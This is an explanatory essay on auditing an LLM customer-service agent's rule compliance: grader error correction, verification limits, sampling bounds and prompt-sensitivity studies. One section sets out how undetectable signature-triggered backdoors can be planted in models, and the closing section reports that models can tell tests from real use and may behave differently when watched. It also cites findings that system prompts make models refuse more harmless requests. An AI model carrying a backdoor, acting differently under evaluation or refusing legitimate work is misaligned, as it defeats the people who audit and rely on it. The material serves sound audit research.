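Human labels also don't help if labellers only check behaviour against the faulty text. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) describes voice agents for debt collection, where a single specification generated the training data, the simulated environment and the tests. A separate audit of that specification and its tests found 11 defects, 3 of which had not shown up in the corresponding test scores. An agent could have passed by following a mistaken procedure perfectly. At least some labellers should therefore judge behaviour against the rule's purpose as well as its wording.

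A model used as a grader may also apply its own standard of harm and largely ignore the clause. Anichkov and colleagues tested this by replacing the clause with one from another profession's code while leaving the response unchanged. After the swap, 91.3% of the grader's violation verdicts changed to "no violation", whereas they would have stayed the same if it had been ignoring the clause.

They also finalised the grader before anyone labelled a response, so they couldn't tune it to match the labels. Specialists then labelled 1,860 items. Agreement was between 0.89 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

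Their grader separately checks whether the response does what the user asked, whether its content conflicts with the clause, and whether it refuses or warns. A fixed formula combines the results, and a warning never cancels a conflict. For example, "I'm not a lawyer, but you would win" still counts as legal advice. This rule matters in practice because nearly three quarters of the warnings came with forbidden content. Of the 14 combinations of model and reasoning mode they tested, 11 produced conflicting content for most of the conflicting requests.

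Even a good grader is less repeatable than an OVAL test. Anichkov and colleagues cite a study by Weng, Feng and Xie in which identical runs of one grader disagreed on 0.7% to 6.8% of verdict pairs. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this, because a server processes requests in batches and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. In the same study, moving a policy's exceptions to a section at the top, without changing its meaning, flipped up to 9.1% of the verdicts beyond that variation.

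### Correcting for the grader's errors

If the shop knows its grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the measured violation rate for the grader's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of compliant answers that it passes, so the false-positive rate is 1 − specificity.

The flagged answers include real violations that the grader caught and compliant answers that it wrongly flagged. If the true violation rate is θ, then

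observed rate = sensitivity · θ + (1 − specificity) · (1 − θ).

Solving this for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contains the same derivation. Both papers state the formula for the share of correct answers, but it works the same way for the share of violations.

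Suppose the shop tests its agent on prompts that invite legal advice, and the grader flags 13% of the answers. Its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.95. The corrected rate is

(0.13 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.85 ≈ 9.4%.

In 1,000 answers, that means about 94 violations, of which the grader flags 85 and misses 9. It also flags 45 of the 906 compliant answers, for a total of 130 flags.

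The shop has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. If lawyers label 100 violations and 100 compliant answers, and the grader then judges 1,000 new answers, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 3% to 14%. Most of this width comes from the specificity estimate. Grading an unlimited number of new answers would narrow the interval only from about 11 percentage points to 10, while labelling 1,000 compliant answers instead of 100 would narrow it to about 6. The shop would therefore gain more precision here by paying lawyers to label more compliant answers than by paying for more test runs.

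The correction works badly with a weak grader. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the denominator can also vary with the model under test. On biology questions from a standard benchmark, one grader's denominator was 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3. Applying the grader's error rates on one model to the other can then be worse than making no correction. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, it produced a confident estimate that favoured the less accurate model. If the shop switches to a new model, it should have a sample of the new model's answers labelled before it compares the new violation rate with the old one.

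### When violations are rare

The 9.4% came from prompts that invite legal advice. In ordinary conversations, most customers ask about deliveries and refunds, so the agent may break R4 far less often. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the shop runs the same grader on all 20,000 conversations from one week.

| | Conversations | Flagged by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of R4 | 2 | about 2 |
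| Compliant conversations | 19,998 | about 1,000 |

The grader flags about 5.01% of the conversations. It would flag 5.00% if the agent never gave legal advice. The violations add about two flags a week, but chance alone makes the weekly total vary by about 30 in either direction. A reviewer would have to read more than 500 flagged conversations, on average, to find one real violation.

The formula can't recover the true rate either, because a labelled sample of ordinary size is too small to measure the grader's specificity precisely enough. If the shop believes the specificity is 0.950 but it is really 0.949, the corrected rate is about 13 in 10,000, which is 13 times the true rate. If it is really 0.951, the corrected rate is negative.

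For half of the flags to be real violations, the grader could wrongly flag only about 1 in 11,000 compliant conversations. The shop would need tens of thousands of labelled conversations to confirm that accuracy, by the same arithmetic that determines how many prompts an auditor must sample.

The shop can reduce false alarms by grading only conversations that touch on the law. If these make up 1% of conversations and contain all the violations, the grader has 200 conversations to judge each week. It would flag about 2 violations and 10 compliant conversations, and a lawyer could read all 12. The shop also needs to audit the filter that selects the 200, because a search for words like "sue" and "rights" in customers' messages would miss conversations where the agent offers legal advice nobody asked for.

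## Covering the inputs by proof or by sampling

A grader judges answers that the agent has already given. The shop also wants to know how the agent will answer messages that nobody has sent yet, and there are too many to try. An auditor can support a claim about untried inputs by proof or by sampling. In a proof, the auditor uses the model's weights to show that no input in some set leads to a forbidden output. In sampling, the auditor tests randomly chosen inputs and calculates a limit on the violation rate.

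### How a verifier proves something about a network

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It proves that the network's output meets the condition for every input in the set, finds an input for which it doesn't, or runs out of time. In a server audit, these results would be pass, fail and unknown.

The difficulty comes from the units that make up a network. Each unit computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies a simple function to it, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If the verifier knew which units would have positive sums, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But n units allow up to 2^n combinations of positive and negative sums. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even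 simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

A problem can be hard in the worst case and still manageable in practice. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allow about 10^90 on/off combinations. Their program, which splits the problem into cases only when necessary, proved several properties, including that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

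Today's best verifiers combine this case-splitting with bounds on each unit's value. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and the auditor wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the bounds gives a maximum of 2, which is too high to prove the claim. The verifier then splits the inputs at zero. If x is positive, ReLU(−x) is 0, and if x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0, so the output is at most 1 in both cases. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

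Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the progress of such tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The collision-avoidance problems, some of which originally ran for days, now have a time limit of 116 seconds. The competition's networks vary widely in size.

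| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence's paraphrases get the same label |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is right for given ranges of positions and speeds |
| Image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if selected pixels change slightly |

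Participants set these problems, and the tools don't solve all of them. The transformer problems use networks that were deliberately made shallow and narrow, with one standard component replaced. In a separate trial on six image classifiers trained to be robust, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample; the winner did so once. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real hardware rounds numbers. An auditor who relies on a proof should therefore record the verifier's version and the software that runs the network.

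### Why nobody can prove R4

Language models are much larger than most of these networks, and their architecture is harder to analyse. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention, the component that moves information between tokens, in the first two layers of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The results cover small neighbourhoods around particular inputs. Ladner and Althoff write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, so they analyse its layers one at a time.

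The problem is decidable, though extremely hard, if either the input length or the number of bits per value has a fixed limit. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves this for certain idealised transformers, the type of network behind language models. It also proves that the problem is undecidable when neither has a fixed limit, meaning that no program could solve it even with unlimited time.

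A deployed model has both limits, so a program could in principle try every input, but 10^5000 possible messages are too many to try in practice. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only send queries and read the answers may, in the worst case, need to try every possible message.

The other obstacle is the specification. A verifier needs a condition that a program can evaluate. R2 nearly provides one, since it forbids the agent to request a refund above $500 unless the context contains an approval. The main problem for R2 is the size of the network. R4 provides no such condition, because even lawyers disagree about what counts as legal advice. The shop could define legal advice as whatever its grader flags and try to prove that the agent never produces it. But the grader's mistakes would carry over into the proof, and the verifier would have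 to analyse two large models instead of one.

The sentence classifier in the competition shows that a formal property may not cover every way of saying the same thing. Its designers turn a sentence and several paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier then checks that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. A customer can still ask the same question in words whose numbers fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

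### Backdoors that an auditor cannot detect

Even an auditor with a complete copy of a network may be unable to rule out sabotage. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret key control the model's output by making a small change to the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The supplier could sell applicants tiny changes to their applications, such as different last digits in the loan amount, that guarantee approval.

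Their first theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning that the holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature, and nobody else can forge it. Under this assumption, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester limited to queries can find an input on which the original and altered versions differ. The altered classifier changes its output when inconspicuous details of the input form a valid signature, so a tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor.

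An auditor who can read the weights might notice the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result for two training methods that produce simple networks with randomly chosen internal features. The malicious trainer uses the prescribed method and honest data, but replaces the random numbers with rigged ones. Even with the weights and the training data, an auditor could not distinguish the resulting network from a clean one without solving a problem that cryptographers and complexity theorists believe to be intractable. For one training method this is a lattice problem, and for the other it is finding a hidden pattern in random data.

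If these assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can reliably certify that an arbitrary classifier from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor. The same applies to certifying robustness, because a network that a small change can fool on every input may be indistinguishable from one that such changes never fool. The theorems don't show that any particular language model has a backdoor, and the stronger one doesn't cover transformers.

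A backdoor also may not affect a measured violation rate, because the rate describes inputs drawn from D and an attacker can choose an input that D almost never produces. Customers would almost never trigger the backdoor by accident, so the agent could break R4 in 0.1% of ordinary conversations and still obey a key holder every time.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss remedies that don't require finding the backdoor. The buyer could demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure with random numbers that the supplier didn't control. Adding noise to inputs can also disable a backdoor, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large the triggering changes are. A little more training may not help, since the signature-based backdoors can survive it. The shop's hash check would not help either, because it would only confirm that the approved weights are still in use, and those weights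 already contain the backdoor.

### What access to the internals adds

Auditors of commercial models have mostly had black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for two further kinds of access. White-box access includes the weights, the values inside the network as it runs, and the ability to train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

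White-box access makes it easier to find failures. An auditor can calculate how each small change to an input affects the chance of a forbidden output, and then try the changes that raise it instead of guessing. Further training can reveal abilities that the model normally doesn't show. An auditor can also test the model without its filters. If the refund agent gives no legal advice in a black-box test, a filter may be blocking it, and someone could later switch that filter off.

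Developers worry about leaks, so Casper and colleagues propose safeguards such as secure research sites and interfaces that let auditors analyse the weights without copying them. They also want audit reports to state what access the auditors had, because a clean result means less if the auditors could only send queries.

Newer work shows how a model's internals can reveal violations that ordinary sampling misses. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) study the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They compare the model's internal values for harmful and harmless example answers and use the difference to steer it towards harmful ones. For each harmful answer they find, they multiply the unsteered model's token probabilities to get the probability that it would have produced that answer. The sum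 of these probabilities can't exceed the true total, so it is a guaranteed lower bound even if the steering works badly. Ordinary sampling gives a lower bound of zero when it finds no harmful answer.

Reading a model's internals is less reliable as evidence of safety. Interpretability tools translate internal values into features with human-readable labels, which an auditor might use to see which concepts the model is processing. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, the features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen concern pathogens. After a small change of wording, the features concern workplace culture instead, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

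Ladner and Althoff tested five families of small models by comparing the 20 strongest features before and after a paraphrase. An overlap of 1 means all the features were the same, and 0 means none were. Replacing one word reduced the average overlap in the worst layer to between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and tool. Rephrasing the whole sentence reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.38. The tools don't account for all of this change, because GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next token after 21% of the one-word replacements. Retraining one tool cut its proven maximum error by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were provably stable.

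Testers have also used a model's internals to measure how thorough their tests are. For ordinary software, they measure the share of code that the tests execute, but a single input executes nearly all the code of a neural network. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of units that at least one test input activates. However, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that tests designed to raise neuron coverage detected fewer defects and used inputs that were less natural. High neuron coverage is therefore not a reason to trust an audit of the refund agent.

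### What zero violations in n tests can show

Without a proof, the auditor has to sample. Suppose the agent breaks a rule with probability p in a randomly drawn conversation. The chance of finding no violation in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. If this chance is below 5% for some value of p, the auditor can reject that value after a clean test. The largest p that the auditor can't reject satisfies

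(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper bound on the violation rate. An auditor who always calculates it this way will get a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small.

| Tests, all without a violation | 95% upper bound | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Guo and Wolfe have 596 prompts for 225 clauses, or about 3 each |
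| 20 | 14% | Ahmed and colleagues used 20 prompts per statement |
| 596 | 0.5% | Guo and Wolfe's whole set |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | A week and a half of the shop's conversations |

Passing three prompts is therefore almost no evidence that an agent follows a clause, since an agent that broke it half the time would still pass all three in one attempt out of eight. The report should also state how it divides the permitted error, because the bound depends on this. Nazeri and colleagues split the error equally between an upper and a lower bound, which at 95% confidence would turn 3/n into about 3.7/n.

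The bound applies only to the distribution from which the auditor drew the tests, so even a perfect score on Guo and Wolfe's 596 prompts would not show that the violation rate in real use is at most 0.5%. To make a claim about its customers, the shop has to draw conversations at random from real use, and those conversations should be independent. If 200 customers ask about the same recalled kettle, their conversations add less information than 200 unrelated ones.

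To show that the agent breaks R4 in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, the shop needs about 30,000 random conversations without a violation. The agent has to be much better than the limit to pass this test reliably. At a true rate of 1 in 20,000, the sample will contain at least one violation 78% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the true rate must be about 1 in 285,000. If the shop finds exactly one violation, it needs about 47,000 conversations in total to support the same claim. These figures assume a grader that makes no mistakes.

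If 1% of conversations touch on the law, as before, the shop can save work by filtering for those and grading only them. An overall rate of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to 1 in 100 among these conversations, so 300 clean ones are enough, provided the filter misses no violations. The shop still needs about 30,000 ordinary conversations to collect those 300.

For much rarer failures, testing takes too long. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) about systems such as aircraft controls, for which engineers may demand fewer than one failure in a billion hours. To show this by the 3/n rule, one test system would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years. At 20,000 conversations a week, the shop would need nearly 3,000 years to show that violations occur in fewer than one in a billion conversations.

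### Running the same prompt many times

A violation rate depends both on which message a customer happens to send and on which answer the model happens to produce. Repeating the same prompt isolates the variation in the model's answers.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, across four temperatures and five random seeds. A grader labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests.

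Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of requests received more than one label. Larsen attributes this to small differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistent grading. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the overall verdict from all 20 answers about 92.5% of the time. That is good agreement for a whole test set, but a report that lists individual prompts as "pass" would be wrong about many of them.

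The unstable requests were concentrated in areas where the boundary is unclear. Larsen classed 89% of the copyright requests as highly unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm. R4 has an equally unclear boundary, so the same question about a customer's rights may get a safe answer one day and legal advice the next.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested four models on about 90 risky prompts at temperature zero, comparing 3 answers per prompt with 100. For every model, some prompts that produced no failures in 3 answers did produce failures in 100. Broadwater also converted the results into expected incidents per 100,000 requests.

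| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Harmful answers and failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| The above and gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma's failure rate is between 2.5 and 11 times that of GPT-OSS, depending on how failure is defined. The absolute rates would apply only to a service whose users send requests like these 90 prompts, and few of the shop's customers do. Broadwater also warns that repeated answers may not be fully independent, which would make the results less certain than calculated.

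Repeating the same prompts cannot replace testing varied ones. Suppose 1% of customers' messages always lead the agent to give legal advice and the rest never do. If the shop tests 50 random messages 20 times each, it has a 61% chance of missing the problem. If it spends the same 1,000 runs on 1,000 different messages, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. To estimate an overall violation rate, the shop should use a new message for each run. Repetition is useful for checking a particular message or for estimating how often the worst messages cause violations.

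### Forecasting violations too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance that a given prompt produces a certain behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. They use these estimates to predict failures that a test of ordinary size would miss. A prompt that produced only refusals in testing may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 such prompts are sent, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

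The highest elicitation probability in a set tends to rise as the set grows, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective prompt. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds, then −log p often falls roughly as a power of n. They fitted this curve to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

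Suppose the shop tests 1,000 messages. One message in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4 for legal advice, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. Moving from one message in 100 to one in 1,000 therefore multiplies the exponent by three quarters, from −4 to −3. If the pattern continues, the exponent is −2.25 for one message in 10,000, a probability of about 0.6%, and about −1.7 for one in 100,000, or about 2%. The shop could therefore expect the worst message among 100,000 to produce legal advice about once in 50 attempts, although none of the messages it tested came close to that probability.

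To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes and models in this experiment, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

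With a factor of ten error, a forecast of 2% could mean anything from 0.2% to 20%. That may be precise enough to justify delaying a launch, but not to certify a violation rate. Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repetition also takes tens of thousands of answers per prompt. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer from the model's token probabilities. A shop that rents its model may not have access to those, and legal advice can take many forms, so the probability of one fixed sentence would not cover it.

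The forecasts were tested for at most a thousand times as many prompts as had been measured, and the small and large sets always came from the same source. The method therefore doesn't account for customers who start asking about different things, or for attackers who adjust their messages after seeing the agent's replies.

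## Dealing with behaviour that depends on the prompt and the setting

A server's PermitRootLogin setting has the same value no matter who reads the file or how. But when a customer asks the refund agent whether to sue over a kettle, the answer may depend on the wording and format of the message, the system prompt, the length of the conversation so far, the available tools and the language. These are all part of the context x, and therefore of the distribution D that defines the violation rate. An auditor who tests R4 only with short, polite questions in English learns only how the agent behaves in that setting.

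The audit record should store the setting with the verdict. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) did this for benchmark results in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, by noting the dataset version and test conditions for each result. When a study omitted these details, they kept only a narrower claim.

### Wording and format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much the accuracy of models of that time changed when only trivial formatting in the prompt varied, such as capital letters, colons and the style of list labels. For each of 53 tasks, they tried ten random formats and subtracted the accuracy under the worst format from the accuracy under the best. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Testing more formats could have increased these differences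 but not reduced them.

Part of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which permitted answer the model assigned the highest probability, rather than reading an answer it had written. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared this method with having a model grade the written answers, using seven newer models and 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model graded the written answers, the standard deviation was half a point.

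Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation, but their data support this better for averages than for single answers. People labelled the answers to 300 questions under all 12 prompt templates. For 73% of the questions, all 12 answers got the same verdict, so for the other 27% at least one template changed the verdict. Such changes can cancel out in an average, but they matter more to an auditor looking for rare violations.

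A refusal rate can also hide inconsistency. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested models on about 10,000 harmless prompts arranged in groups of paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of them. For every refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted and scored how differently the model processed them. They counted a refusal as confused if it scored 0.75 or more, which was true of 40.9% of Mistral's refusals but only 0.4% of Qwen's.

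The cut-off exaggerates this difference. The average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, so the 0.75 cut-off is just above Mistral's average and well above Qwen's. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.65 would have given about 99% for Mistral and 72% for Qwen. For R4, the shop could use a simpler measure, the share of paraphrase groups in which some answers break the rule and others don't.

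### System prompts

A system prompt is supposed to change behaviour, so a large effect isn't necessarily a fault. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse research requests about proteins. In a side experiment, they sent 36 requests to five models under four framings, with five answers each. One framing had no system prompt, one described the model as a careful senior researcher, one described the user as an approved researcher, and a restrictive one told the model to refuse when in doubt.

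| Model | Refusal rates across the four framings | Range in points | Range without the restrictive framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4–100% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6–87.2% | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.4–31.1% | 26.7 | 10.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0–35.6% | 35.6 | 0 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0–86.7% | 86.7 | 0 |

The last column shows that Mistral Large 3 and Nova Pro changed only when the system prompt told them to refuse more. An operator would want that change, so it doesn't count against them in the comparison with the two Claude models, which look far more stable than the others.

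The Claude models' overall refusal rates also could not change much between framings. The models refused every request about borderline or dangerous proteins under all four framings, so only the harmless third of the requests could make a difference. Sonnet's refusal rate on that third rose from 41.7% to 61.7%, which raised its overall rate by 6.7 points. Most of the Claude refusals came from a content filter in Anthropic's serving stack, so the result describes the service customers use. The same weights might behave differently without the filter.

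The choice of grader mattered even more for DeepSeek R1. The usual graders were unavailable, and one substitute applied the label "non-responsive" to 58% of the answers it graded, including long technical ones. Weidener and colleagues therefore stopped counting that label as a refusal. R1's refusal rates were 93.3% without a system prompt and 77.2% under the restrictive framing when the label was counted, and 15.0% and 31.1% when it was not. For the same answers, the restrictive framing therefore reduced refusals under one definition and increased them under the other.

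A model that refuses more often may have become better at recognising harmful requests, or it may simply have become more cautious about everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate these effects with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

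d′ = z(H) − z(F)

measures how well the refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

measures reluctance to refuse. A cautious model has a low c.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight types of system prompt, each at three levels of detail. The type of prompt accounted for 28.6% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8.0% of the corresponding variation in d′. More detailed prompts made models refuse more without reliably improving d′.

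Prompts that prioritised answering gave an average c of 0.553, and those that prioritised refusing gave 0.302. If d′ stays at 2.4, close to the average, this drop in c raises the share of harmful requests refused from 74% to 82% and the share of harmless requests refused from 4.0% to 6.7%.

The evidence is weaker for the most capable models. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. A person checked 105 of their responses and agreed with the automatic labels on 69% of them.

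If the shop adds a stern warning about legal advice to its system prompt, R4 violations will probably fall. The agent may also start turning away customers who only want to return a kettle, but an auditor will notice this only if the tests include legitimate requests. As long as R1 passes, the auditor only has to test the approved system prompt. If the prompt changes, the auditor has to repeat the behaviour tests.

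### Testing whether a change had an effect

Two batches of answers to the same prompt will differ a little because the model samples its output. Many researchers ignore this. In a review cited by Ulurmak and Kurban, Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a permutation test that needs no access to the weights. The auditor collects an equal number of answers to the original prompt and the changed one. A program calculates how similar the original answers are to each other and how similar they are to the new ones, then measures the gap between the two sets of similarities. It repeats the calculation many times, each time after shuffling all the answers into two random groups. If few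 of the shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, the change in the prompt probably had an effect.

For R4, the shop can shuffle the verdicts instead. Suppose 20 answers under the old prompt contain no violation and 20 under the new prompt contain five. If the prompt makes no difference, the chance that all five would fall in the new group is

C(20, 5) / C(40, 5) = 15,504 / 658,008 ≈ 2.4%,

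where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four violations instead of five, the chance is 5.3%, which misses the usual 5% threshold even though the measured rate has risen from 0% to 20%.

Small tests miss large effects. Rauba and colleagues tested eight mostly small models, allowing 5% false alarms, and their test detected between 2% and 23% of the real changes, depending on the model. An auditor who finds no significant difference should not report that the prompt change was harmless.

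### Choosing which settings to test

Since R1 fixes the system prompt, the auditor of the refund agent can vary the other five factors. The levels below are examples.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | neutral | angry | rambling | full of legal terms |
| Format | chat message | email | web form | pasted letter |
| Earlier messages | 0 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
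| Tools | none | order lookup | lookup and refund | lookup that fails |
| Language | English | Spanish | German | Polish |

Five factors with four levels each allow 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Software testers often reduce such a list by pairwise testing, which requires only that every pair of levels from different factors occurs together at least once. Wording and format alone have 16 pairs, so no plan can have fewer than 16 runs. In this case 16 are enough:

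11111, 12234, 13342, 14423, 21222, 22143, 23431, 24314, 31333, 32412, 33124, 34241, 41444, 42321, 43213, 44132.

Each digit gives the level of one factor, in the order of the table. The run 24314, for example, is an angry pasted letter in Polish after ten earlier messages, with no tools. The five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 160 in total. Each run covers ten of these combinations, and the plan's 16 runs cover each combination exactly once.

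Pairwise testing can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. The 16 runs contain 160 of the 640 combinations of three levels. If the agent gives legal advice only to angry customers who write in German after 30 earlier messages, this plan misses the problem, because its only angry run with 30 earlier messages (23431) is in English. Covering all 640 combinations takes 64 runs. Neither plan covers levels that nobody listed, such as a customer who writes in Turkish.

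Since the agent's answers vary by chance, each setting needs many conversations.

### Mean, spread and worst case

Suppose the auditor tests 200 messages that touch on the law in each of the 16 settings. Twelve settings produce no violation of R4, three produce two each, and one produces 18. The auditor can summarise this in several ways:

- The mean is 24 violations in 3,200 conversations, or 0.75%.
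- The spread is 9 points, from 0% to 9%.
- The worst case is 9%.

The mean gives every setting equal weight, but customers' conversations are not spread evenly across settings. If the worst setting accounts for 1% of the shop's law-related conversations and the others keep their average of 0.2%, the expected violation rate is about 0.29%. At 200 such conversations a week, that is about 30 violations a year, 9 of them in the worst setting. The shop needs this weighted mean to estimate how many customers will receive legal advice.

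The spread across settings shows how misleading a test in a single setting could have been, so Sclar and colleagues recommend that researchers report a range of results across formats. But a small spread does not show that an agent complies, because an agent that breaks the rule half the time in every setting has a spread of zero.

The worst setting's rate matters most if one group of customers is always in that setting, or if somebody can choose it deliberately. Chance also distorts this figure the most. If the true rate were 0.75% in every setting, there would still be about a two in three chance of seeing four or more violations (a rate of 2% or higher) in at least one of them. Chance can't plausibly explain 18 violations, but the auditor should test the worst setting again with new messages before quoting its rate.

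The auditor also can't identify the cause from these 16 runs alone. Any two runs share exactly one level, so each pair of levels in the bad run appears in no other run. The auditor can change one factor of that run at a time and see which changes stop the violations. If only changing the language from Polish to English stops them, the shop could send Polish questions about the law to its staff and leave the agent otherwise unchanged.

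For R4, the audit report should give the weighted mean and the worst case, with the list of settings. The spread adds little here because the lowest rate is zero.

### When the model recognises a test

Testing a model can change its behaviour, whereas reading a server's configuration file doesn't change how the server runs. The test is part of the model's context, and a model that recognises it may break its rules less often than it does with customers because it is being tested, or more often because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In either case, the violation rate from the test doesn't match the rate in ordinary use.

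In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seems to have emerged naturally. A transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The researchers calculated each model's AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

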